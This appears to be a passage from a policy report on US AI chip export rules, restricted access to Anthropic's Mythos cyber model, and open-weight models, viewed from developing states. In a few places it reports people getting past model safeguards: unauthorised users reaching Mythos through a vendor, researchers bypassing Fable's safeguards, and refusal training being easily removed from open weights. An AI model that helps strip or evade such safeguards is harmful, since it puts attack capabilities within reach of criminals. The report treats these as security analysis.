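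States could also build an alternative supplier. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that middle-sized powers could train competitive frontier models by pooling their chips, people and data. This would make threats from the United States or China less effective, but it would also create another frontier developer, whose work would carry its own risks.

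None of these arrangements would restrain a country whose AI was powerful enough to let it break any agreement without consequences. *Sharing the AI Windfall* concedes this and offers no solution. More modestly, it suggests carrying out agreements in small, reversible steps, so that neither side is ever owed much. A developing state could ask for electricity, training and the backup service first, and make its own concessions as each arrived.

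## Do country tiers for chips reduce the risk other states bear?

In January 2025 the United States published the most detailed scheme so far for deciding which countries may buy advanced AI chips, and on what terms. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted the world's countries into three tiers. The bureau runs American export controls, which also cover most advanced chips made abroad because their makers rely on American technology. The government never enforced the rule, but it shows how a supplier might ration access for security reasons.

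### What the Diffusion Rule allowed

The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners, such as Japan, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. Their companies could generally buy the best chips without a licence. None of the countries in this tier belonged to the Group of 77.

The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the countries under American arms embargoes. China and Russia were the most important, but Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* also lists Afghanistan, Cambodia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Haiti, Sudan and Zimbabwe. The bureau would normally refuse applications to supply them, as it had before. The remaining countries were in the middle tier, which put Kenya, Bangladesh, India and Brazil alongside Poland, Switzerland and Israel.

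The rule measured computing power in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a standard high-end chip at the time, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. Dividing the middle tier's limits by that figure gives the equivalent number of H100s.

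| Route open to a middle-tier country | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| National cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| National cap if the government gave security assurances | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One validated local operator, by the end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
| One validated local operator, in 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

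Small orders needed no licence and did not count towards the national cap. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* criticised the cap for being the same for every middle-tier country, "be it India or the Solomon Islands". It would have allowed one H100 for every 29,000 or so people in India and one for every 16 in the Solomon Islands.

A data-centre company could far exceed its country's cap by becoming a "national validated end user". To qualify, it had to meet security requirements, disclose its dealings with governments and militaries in embargoed countries, and pass a review by several American agencies. The bureau still set limits meant to keep each operator about 12 months behind the largest training clusters. Companies from the top tier could apply for a universal version of this status, which let them place up to 7% of their computing power in any one country outside the top tier and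 up to 25% in all such countries combined.

The rule also controlled model weights for the first time. Exporting the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations required a licence, which the bureau would normally refuse outside the top tier. Companies based in the top tier could store their own weights in middle-tier countries if they took specified security measures. Open-weight models and closed models weaker than the best open one were exempt. The bureau reasoned that no known open model had passed the threshold, and that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks for the time being.

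The rule placed no new restrictions on hosted access. A Kenyan bank could have kept using the best American models over the internet, but the Kenyan government could not have obtained its own copy of one. This is close to the distinction between hosted access and weights in the fairness argument.

### What Kenya could have bought

Kenya could have imported about 50,000 H100s under ordinary licences by the end of 2027. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so 50,000 would have cost around $1.6 billion, more than the national government budgeted for health in 2025–26. They would have drawn about 70 megawatts, roughly 3% of the country's peak electricity demand.

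Countries like Kenya own far fewer chips than the cap allowed. In 2025 the African company Cassava Technologies planned to install 3,000 Nvidia processors in South Africa and about 12,000 more across Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria over several years. A Kenyan university wanting 500 chips could have used the small-order exemption. Even India's public pool of about 38,000 processors in late 2025, some less powerful than an H100, would have fitted under the cap.

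Lack of money and electricity limited most developing states much more than the rule's cap on chips did. The cap mattered more to governments that wanted to build large data centres, such as those of the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia.

The cap was also high enough to weaken its safety purpose. If Kenya had put all 50,000 chips in one cluster, it could have performed 10²⁶ operations in three weeks to two months, depending on how efficiently the chips ran. The bureau used that amount of training computation as its threshold for models whose weights were too dangerous to export freely. By 2027 such a model would probably have been well behind the frontier, so the cap would have delayed, but not prevented, the spread of dangerous capabilities.

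### From tiers to deals

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, officials said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. The rule remained in the regulations, but the administration told its officials not to enforce it, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* explains.

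Bilateral deals replaced the Diffusion Rule. The United States agreed that month to support a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and in November 2025 it authorised sales to two state-backed companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. A GB300 is at least twice as powerful as an H100, so either company's full allowance would have exceeded the old national cap. A validated operator could also have bought that much under the Diffusion Rule, but through a published process that was also open to companies in Ghana or Peru.

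The American AI exports programme, which President Trump ordered in July 2025, invites groups of companies to offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, data centres, models, security and applications. The government can help with finance and diplomacy. A developing state may get a working system sooner this way, but the system would depend on American suppliers at every level.

The State Department added a diplomatic club, Pax Silica, in December 2025. Its members sign a non-binding declaration on securing supply chains for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Singapore joined at the launch, Qatar and the Emirates in January 2026, and India in February. All four belong to the Group of 77, but they can offer capital, minerals, engineers or factories, which most of the Group's members lack. The club deals with reliable supply and dependence on rivals, and does not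 commit members to testing frontier models or limiting their training.

The administration meanwhile relaxed its position on China. In January, conditions published in the Federal Register (2026) let the bureau license some advanced chips for China, though not Nvidia's newest. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the number shipped to American customers. If Americans bought a million of one chip, Chinese buyers could in principle receive 500,000, ten times the number of H100s that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed Kenya. China, the main target of American controls, could thus be offered far more chips than Kenya, which posed almost no threat.

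### The November 2026 rule

For years, Chinese companies could legally rent chips in other countries instead of importing them. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the US Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that Chinese firms train models this way in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand.

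The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, restricts the practice. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already supply such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.

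A Chinese company that stayed just under the threshold could train a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 in about six weeks to four months, but a run of 10²⁶ operations would take it four to ten years. The threshold therefore allows research and ordinary services while blocking frontier training in any single data centre. The bureau counts linked data centres together, but a company that rented from several unconnected ones might be harder to catch.

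The rule also requires a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau thinks chips are likely to be diverted. All five belong to the Group of 77. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The bureau warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the export system.

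The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that he had never before seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written.

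The same document formally abolished the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, its national caps and its control on model weights.

| Buyer or destination | Present rule for advanced chips |
|---|---|
| China and other countries under American arms embargoes | Licence required; China can receive some chips within the volume limit |
| Other countries on older control lists, such as Azerbaijan and Bahrain | Licence required |
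| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Licence required, except for American-owned buyers |
| Most other countries, including Kenya and Bangladesh | No licence required on grounds of destination |
| A company with a Chinese parent, in any country | Licence required |
| A data centre in any country that supplies embargoed countries' companies above the threshold | Licence required |

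The requirement for companies with Chinese parents dates from 2023, and officials confirmed in May 2026 that they still enforced it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. These rules cover only hardware, and a separate American order in June 2026 dealt with access to hosted models.

### Diversion, alliance or safety

The Diffusion Rule gave two criteria for the top tier. A government had to have measures to stop advanced technology from being diverted, and its companies had to be likely to use AI in ways that served the security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its partners. Neither criterion concerns whether the country tests models, regulates developers or prepares for accidents.

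Kenya and Singapore helped found an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. Two months later, the rule placed them in the middle tier and put New Zealand and Taiwan, which were not founding members, in the top tier. It also placed Poland and Portugal in the middle tier even though they belong to NATO, so the tiers did not simply follow military alliances either.

Safety practices counted for more for companies than for countries. A validated operator had to secure its chips and vet its customers, and in return it could build a cluster several times larger than its country's cap. A careful firm in Nairobi could earn better treatment, even though the Kenyan government could not move the country into the top tier by passing a good AI law. The administration abolished this part of the scheme before anyone could find out whether it worked.

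The new list is based more openly on the risk of diversion, and it includes Singapore even though Singapore is a member of Pax Silica. The exemption for American-owned buyers depends on nationality, so an American data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor avoids the licence requirement that applies to a Malaysian one with the same security and customers. There is a practical reason for this difference, since American regulators can punish an American parent company more easily, but the exemption also gives American companies an advantage over their Malaysian competitors.

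The Singaporean government objected to the implication that it tolerates evasion. It called the country a trusted hub with a strong rule of law and said it did not condone companies using their links to Singapore to break other countries' laws (Ang 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*).

### Smuggling, and what the controls achieved

The concern about diversion has a basis. The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company, over possible breaches of export controls, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). American authorities say Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Malaysia is checking whether Megaspeed's local subsidiary re-exported chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's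 subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). None of this establishes that Megaspeed broke the law. In another case, prosecutors have charged a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. Their median estimate was 140,000, nearly three times the cap that the Diffusion Rule would have set for Kenya. The range is too wide to show how well the controls work. But the smuggling does show that some chips get past the controls, and that the controls restrict supply, since buyers have little reason to pay smugglers for what they can easily buy legally.

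Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on high-end chips. Yet a gap in the rules had allowed DeepSeek to buy hardware good enough for a very capable model. It trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first American controls and that the United States banned only in October 2023.

Open models take several months to match the leading ones, and Chinese companies build many of them, so the delay gives a rough idea of the controls' overall effect. Some of the delay may be due to the controls, but American companies also had more money and a head start before the controls began in October 2022. Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad throughout this period. The November rule will be a better test, but a few weeks is too little time to judge it.

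At most, this evidence shows that chip controls slow Chinese frontier developers somewhat, at least while rented and smuggled chips remain available. There is little evidence that the controls have slowed frontier work elsewhere, because few other countries were attempting it.

### The danger inside the supplier's borders

Slowing Chinese developers could reduce the risk that other countries bear, but the effect is easy to overstate. Suppose that risk from development is proportional to computing power. On the UN panel's figures, the United States accounts for 75% of computing power, China for 15% and all other countries for 10%. Controls that halved China's computing power would then reduce the total risk by 7.5%. If they also halved the computing power of every other country except the United States, the reduction would be 12.5%, and American developers would be responsible for about 86%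 of the remaining risk.

Even that assumes no one else buys the withheld chips. Factories can make only so many advanced chips, and the January 2026 conditions for sales to China require that those sales not use manufacturing capacity needed for American customers. When a control stops a sale to China or Malaysia, an American laboratory may well buy the chips instead. The world's total computing power then stays the same, and more of it goes to the developers that already have the most.

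Defenders of the controls can reply that a longer American lead gives laboratories time to test their models before rivals catch up. The Diffusion Rule similarly argued that holding back the most advanced weights and largest clusters would allow time to understand each generation of models and develop safeguards. But American companies also race one another, and neither rule obliges them to use their lead for safety. The rules limit where others may build large clusters but not what the leading developers train in their own, so a government in Dhaka that worries about losing control of AI would still have reason to worry about those developers.

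The rules are more relevant to theft and misuse. The Diffusion Rule's security standards would have protected everyone by making it harder to steal weights stored in foreign data centres. The administration dropped those standards and kept the part directed at China. The bureau justifies the November rule by citing the danger that embargoed countries will use AI for weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation against the United States. Bangladesh has reason to fear cyberattacks too, but some of its possible attackers can buy chips freely, and any of them can use a published model.

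### Seen from a third country

A Kenyan minister could reasonably have defended the Diffusion Rule. It did not restrict hosted models, allowed Kenya more chips than it could afford, and set public conditions for getting more. It also treated small and large middle-tier countries alike, which is better treatment than a poor country can expect from private bargaining. If the rule had reduced theft or delayed criminals' access to a dangerous model, Kenya would have become somewhat safer while giving up almost nothing.

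The licensing system would also have produced information for the bureau, which wanted "visibility into the locations, end users, and end uses" of advanced chips. Any future agreement to pause or inspect frontier training would need such a record, and a worldwide licence could have supplied much of it. Under the present rules, the American government collects much less information about countries that need no licence, and the data belong to it rather than to an international body that Kenya could consult.

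The minister would have found it harder to defend how the rule was made. The United States alone set the tiers and could change them. A middle-tier government could double its cap by giving assurances, but the official list of governments that had done so was still empty in July 2025, according to CustomsMobile's *Artificial Intelligence Authorization Countries* (2025). By then the rule no longer had any practical force. Someone who planned a data centre around the January 2025 allowances would have had to discard the plan in May. A Malaysian or Brazilian investor who took the rule's withdrawal as a return to open trade would have faced a new licence requirement 18 months later.

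Countries on the November list now face practical burdens. Licences can delay projects, and local companies have to compete with exempt American ones. Malaysian and Thai data centres may lose Chinese customers, while their governments must help enforce the rule or risk punishment. With less computing power, Chinese laboratories might also publish fewer open models, which would affect users in poor countries. In return, the listed countries get a somewhat lower chance that China will use American chips for weapons or cyberattacks, which may matter less to the Brazilian government than to the American one.

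Country tiers are most useful to a third country when they give careful operators more access and also place obligations on the supplier. The Diffusion Rule partly linked access to care, but neither it nor its successor places such obligations on the supplier. An importing country still has something to trade, because the United States cannot inspect every warehouse in Johor and needs Malaysian customs officers to trace re-exported chips. In exchange, Malaysia could ask for a licence and also ask American laboratories to share safety test results and report incidents promptly, which would address dangers that its customs officers cannot stop.

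## Does access to frontier models protect a country? The Mythos case of 2026

American chip rules did not restrict hosted access, but a developer can still refuse to sell it. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software, but would not sell it to most customers. Governments that feared attacks using such a model soon asked for access so they could find the flaws first.

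### The model and its first users

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names the 12 organisations that launched the access programme, among them Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use of Mythos to find and repair flaws in their own and open-source software before other companies had similar models. Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system used in firewalls, for 27 years.

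The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a clear improvement over earlier models. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours, and it succeeded in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result shows a danger to small, poorly protected networks but is weaker evidence of a danger to well-defended ones. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a later version of Mythos completed all the Institute's attack simulations.

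Unauthorised users got past the restrictions on Mythos on the day of its announcement by going through an outside vendor's systems, according to ThePrint's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026). Anthropic said it had found no sign that these users affected its own systems.

### Governments outside the programme

The first group included no Indian bank, company or government agency. On 23 April India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, met bank leaders and called the threat "unprecedented". Three days later the national cyber agency, CERT-In, told organisations to assume that attackers could exploit any newly published flaw within hours, and to install critical patches within 24 hours. The government also opened talks with Anthropic. British banks were closer to getting access, since Anthropic had said on 16 April that they would have it within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic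 Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026).

India's instant-payment system handles more than 18 billion transactions a month and connects to other national systems, such as the Aadhaar identity scheme. Kazim Rizvi, who founded the Indian think tank The Dialogue, told ThePrint that a model like Mythos could combine mediocre flaws across several systems within hours, so it would not need to find one catastrophic flaw.

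African officials and companies had similar worries, though they did not always mention Mythos. MyBroadband reported that most South African firms had no early access, and quoted a warning that the gap would widen between organisations that could test their defences against AI and those that could not. In September a Nigerian central bank official, speaking generally about cyber risk in AI-driven banking, warned that a weakness in one bank or technology supplier could destabilise the whole financial system (Ujah, 2026, *Nigeria*).

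In Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma*, Indonesian analyst Tuhu Nugraha made the broader complaint that selective access gives a few countries time to prepare while others must react once the capability has spread.

### June: more partners, then none

On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by that measure makes sense for a company trying to prevent the largest disasters, but it disadvantages small countries. An attack that closed every bank in Ghana would affect about 35 million people, so no purely Ghanaian institution could qualify.

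According to Outlook Business' *What is Anthropic's Mythos AI and What Does India's Access Mean?* (2026), which cites the Financial Times, the countries that joined were Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, eight European countries and India. India was the only Group of 77 member on the list, and no African or Latin American country was included. But SWIFT, which carries payment messages between banks almost everywhere, also got access.

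A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It was the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5, but with safeguards that blocked most hacking tasks. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. Customers in developing countries could now buy access to most of the model's abilities, but not the ones the Indian government wanted for testing its systems.

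On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

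The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but if its tests were right, the order kept foreigners from getting help that a Chinese company already offered.

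The government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and withdrew the order on 30 June. Fable returned worldwide the next day. Foreign members of Glasswing waited longer for Mythos while Anthropic discussed their access with the government. DW reports that OpenAI also received a request to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

It is unclear when the Indian government first got access. Rediff's *Indian Firms Gain Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI For Cybersecurity* (2026) reported on 6 June that government agencies and private firms had it. But on 3 July S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's IT ministry, said India was still negotiating with the United States for access, according to Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). The order may have interrupted the plan, or Anthropic may have admitted only a few companies. CERT-In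 had access by early November, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026).

### Who counts as a trusted partner

In June the G7 discussed giving "trusted partners" access to leading American models, which would be a middle course between barring all foreigners and selling to anyone. The Glasswing list suggests that mainly American allies might qualify, since India and Switzerland were the only newcomers on it that were not allies.

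It is sensible to consider a customer's country as well as the customer, because a government can order a company on its territory to hand over its access or use the model against someone else. But a list of trusted countries would exclude a bank in Kenya that has good security, while admitting a careless contractor in Belgium. The first known breach came through a vendor when the programme had only about 50 members, most of them American. Screening each customer would guard against such breaches better than a country list.

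A country list would also leave Kenya with no say in the decision, because the G7 has no developing members. If the G7 published its security conditions and let any organisation apply, a Kenyan bank would at least know what it had to fix to qualify.

### Who can use Mythos now

Anthropic moved towards open applications in the second half of 2026. On 21 August it began letting customers run security tools that use Mythos in the background. In October it opened a programme with three levels of direct access (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

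| Route | What the user can do | Who can apply | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security tools that run Mythos | Receive patches or alerts without giving the model instructions | Customers of Anthropic or its partners | Depends on the product |
| Defense Access | Investigate attacks, analyse malicious software, confirm flaws | Organisations and individuals | Target of two days |
| Red Team Access | Carry out authorised attacks and write code that exploits flaws | Organisations with proven testing teams, including government teams | Target of two weeks, now longer |
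| Specialized Access | Test critical systems such as power grids and transfers between banks | Organisations that need more than Red Team Access | No target; Anthropic consults the US government |

Anthropic's published conditions for the first two levels of direct access include no nationality requirement. A central bank in Africa could apply for Defense Access with its registration details, a description of its security work and proof of basic precautions. Red Team Access would be harder to get, because the evidence Anthropic asks for includes professional certificates and past test reports, which a new team may lack. If the bank wanted to test its interbank payment system with the fewest restrictions, its application would also go to the US government.

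Price is a smaller obstacle. The newest version costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (tokens are the pieces of text a model processes), according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The British tests allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, which would cost at most $4,000 at those prices. A bank can afford that more easily than the engineers it needs to fix the flaws the model finds.

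### Whether other people's patches protect everyone

The best defence of the original selection is that much of the world runs the same software. When the Linux Foundation's developers repair the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers and Android phones, they can protect a phone in Lima as well as one in London. ABI Research likewise argues that large vendors can deal with the flaws that threaten the most people, though it also thinks the selection increases those vendors' advantage over everyone else. The African commentator enamara, in *One company's conscience is not a governance framework*, concedes that African banks gain when Amazon or Microsoft repairs its products but replies that "inherited security is inherited fragility".

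A patch protects only those who install it. In March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used that flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers, most of them unpatched, in about 150 countries. According to ThePrint, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, estimates that the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its first confirmed use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2019 to less than a day in 2026.

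A patch can put slow organisations in more danger for a time. Before Mythos finds a flaw, attackers have to find it themselves. Once the patch is public, they can compare the old and new code to see what changed, as GLM-5.3 did in Epoch AI's Firefox test. A bank that updates within a day benefits from the patch, but one that takes a month is exposed for weeks to far more attackers than before. Access to Mythos would help the slow bank only if it also had staff who could test and install updates quickly.

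Even Glasswing's members struggled to keep up. Puresource News reports that users had patched only 75 of the critical and high-severity flaws by early June. InfoQ (2026) puts the total found at 6,202, so if the 75 belong to the same set, about 1% had been repaired. Anthropic called checking, reporting and patching flaws the bottleneck. These repairs therefore cannot have given the rest of the world much protection in the first two months, though the number of repairs has probably grown since.

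Nobody at Apple or Google, however, has a reason to search for flaws in software that only one country uses, such as a Nigerian tax portal or a Kenyan hospital's records system. If no outside company repairs such software, a country excluded from the frontier model has to look for flaws with a weaker tool. This supports Rizvi's concern about India's national systems, whose code foreign vendors do not maintain.

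It is hard to measure how much weaker the tool was. Krishnan said that India could do 60–70% of its testing with models it already had. But a government that repaired two-thirds of its flaws could still be breached, since an attacker with a stronger model might need only one of the others. In the British network simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps, 73% of Mythos's average of 22, but only Mythos ever reached the end.

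Better models also cannot stop every break-in. In July 2025 criminals stole more than $100 million through a company that connects smaller banks to Brazil's instant-payment system. Police said an employee had sold the criminals his login details. Stricter limits on what one employee's account could do would probably have helped more than searching the code for flaws.

Reports of attacks since April do not show how much harm exclusion from Mythos caused. On 4 December the Bank of Ghana disclosed more than 200,000 attempts in one day to breach financial systems and called containing AI-powered attacks its immediate priority, according to headlines in GhanaMMA's *Thousands of AI agents are constantly trying to breach financial systems* (2026). Ordinary automated tools can also make attempts on that scale, and the headlines do not give the number that succeeded. Even with that number, measuring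 the harm from exclusion would require comparing similar banks with and without access to Mythos.

The evidence therefore supports both sides, but for different software. Countries outside the programme probably gained something from repairs to common products, if they installed them, but they gained almost nothing for systems built domestically, where access to Mythos could have helped.

The delay also used up much of the advantage of early access. About 30 weeks passed between Anthropic's announcement and the report that CERT-In had access. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail frontier models in cyber skills by six to seven months. By that estimate, CERT-In got Mythos at about the time attackers could expect to download a model comparable to the April version. Newer versions of Mythos may still give CERT-In a lead, but India lost months in which it could have repaired its systems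 before attackers were likely to have a comparable model.

### What wider access would have added

Every new organisation with access adds passwords that could be stolen and employees who might misuse the model. Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation has a 1% chance a year of letting an outsider use it. The roughly 200 members after the June expansion would then average two such leaks a year. Adding one agency from each of about 130 developing states would raise the average to 3.3. That is a substantial increase, but most of the leaks would still come from the members Anthropic had already chosen.

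Anthropic could close a leaked account, but it could not make the intruder forget any flaws the model had already found.

Governments might also misuse the model deliberately. A national cyber agency may work closely with the intelligence services, and a tool that finds flaws in a bank's system can also help a government break into a journalist's phone. Researchers have found Pegasus, commercial spyware sold to governments, on the phones of journalists in Mexico. Giving access only to wealthy governments would not remove the concern, since WannaCry relied on an attack tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and then lost.

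Access also carries some risk for the recipient. An agency that uses Mythos to search a national identity system for flaws has to show the system's code to a foreign company, and Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default. That may help explain why CERT-In began slowly, with limited data in an isolated environment. An IT ministry source said "the cure should not be worse than the problem".

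People who want access can accept that these dangers justify some limits. According to TechCentral, Christian Sewing, the head of Deutsche Bank, said in April that "everyone is trying to gain access" but that it was right to limit access for now. An Indian or Ghanaian official could agree and still object to how Anthropic or the American government chose who got access first.

Withholding Mythos addressed only the risk from the model's spread, since Anthropic continued to develop it and had announced three further versions by November. In the company's own test of whether its models can rediscover known software flaws, Mythos 5.1 scored 78% and Mythos 5.2 scored 90%.

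### Briefings, supervised scans and national agencies

Anthropic could share what Mythos finds without sharing the model. It planned to brief central banks, according to UC Today's *Anthropic to Brief Central Banks as Mythos Triggers Financial Security Fears*. But a list of unrepaired flaws sent to 130 governments would itself be worth stealing. It would be safer to tell central banks which products will need urgent updates and when the patches will arrive, so they can have staff ready. Nugraha wants developing countries to run a shared early-warning system, which could pass such notices to banks, power companies and ministries.

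Developing states could also ask for help with open-source programs that many of them use. In August Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for organisations that secure open-source software. DHIS2, a health-information system that ministries in dozens of poorer countries run, would be a good candidate. A single repair could help all of them if somebody also paid to install it.

Supervised scans would also cover local software. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a user of such a tool might receive a suggested patch but could not ask Mythos to write an attack. This removes much of the danger while giving a hospital most of what it needs. Some danger remains because a description of a flaw can also help an attacker. The tool should search only code that the customer owns, but this is hard to enforce because anyone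 can copy an open-source program and submit it.

Giving direct access only to national cyber agencies would keep the number of users small. It would suit India, which already has an agency with technical staff and authority over critical systems. A small island state may have neither, so several neighbours might share one team. That team could begin with Defense Access and scan only systems whose owners had agreed. An outside body could review the team's logs to check that it was not looking for ways to break into opponents' phones.

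Any of these arrangements could end as abruptly as access did in June, for CERT-In as much as for a private customer. But losing access would do less harm to an agency that uses a model to find and repair flaws than to a clinic that relies on one every day, because repairs already made would remain. A new agency with uncertain access should therefore start with its country's payment system, power grid and hospitals, and install each repair before searching for the next flaw.

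## Do open-weight models give developing states access without adding danger?

A government that runs a published model on its own computers does not risk a cut-off like the one foreign users of Anthropic's models faced in June 2026. The American AI researcher Andrew Ng argued in Noema's *China’s Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power* that the cut-off pushed many governments towards open-weight models, since nobody can take the weights away once a country has them. However, criminals who obtain the weights can keep them too.

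### What publication allows and what it rules out

AISI points out that anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can run it without sending data to the developer, adapt it to a task and rely on a version that the developer cannot change or withdraw. That privacy would suit an agency like CERT-In, which hesitated to show its systems' code to a foreign company. Some safety research also requires the weights. With them, a university in Nairobi could study how a model fails in Swahili without asking permission.

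Publishing a model's weights also removes most of the tools for preventing misuse, because the developer cannot watch for suspicious requests, ban users or fix a weak safeguard on other people's machines. Developers can still train a model to refuse harmful requests, but AISI finds that people who have the weights can often undo this training easily.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, adds that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they retrain it, and that standard tests often miss the change. This is a problem for developing states, because retraining a model in a local language is one of their main reasons for wanting the weights. A ministry that adapted a model to Hausa would have to test the model's safeguards again in Hausa. Licences offer little protection against misuse. Meta's terms prohibited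 military use of its open models, but people linked to the Chinese military allegedly used one.

### What it costs to run a leading open model

The weights are usually free, but states still have to pay for chips to run them. The cost depends mostly on memory, since the chips have to hold all of a model's parameters. Operators often compress each parameter to four bits, or half a byte, so a trillion parameters take up about 500 gigabytes. Holding them takes at least seven H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each.

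The table applies this arithmetic to three open models. The sizes of the first two come from The Wire China, and the third comes from the venture investor Tunguz. The H100 prices are based on the 2025 price of $500,000 for 16 chips, and the power figures include cooling.

| Model | Parameters | Memory for the weights | Enough hardware to run it | Approximate price | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
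| Gemma 4 (Google) | 31 billion | 16 GB | One high-end gaming card | A few thousand dollars | 0.5 kW |
| DeepSeek V4 | 1.6 trillion | 800 GB | 16 H100s | $500,000 | 22 kW |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 24 H100s | $750,000 | 34 kW |

A state could also rent chips. Eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips have enough memory for Kimi K3, and each rented for about $7.19 an hour in late November 2026, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Renting all eight continuously would cost about $500,000 a year.

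Almost any national government, large bank or telephone company could afford that, but a district hospital could not, and most universities in poor countries would struggle. The money would pay for only one installation, which might serve a ministry but not a whole population. Shen (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that even Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers for Kimi K3 in July because it was short of compute.

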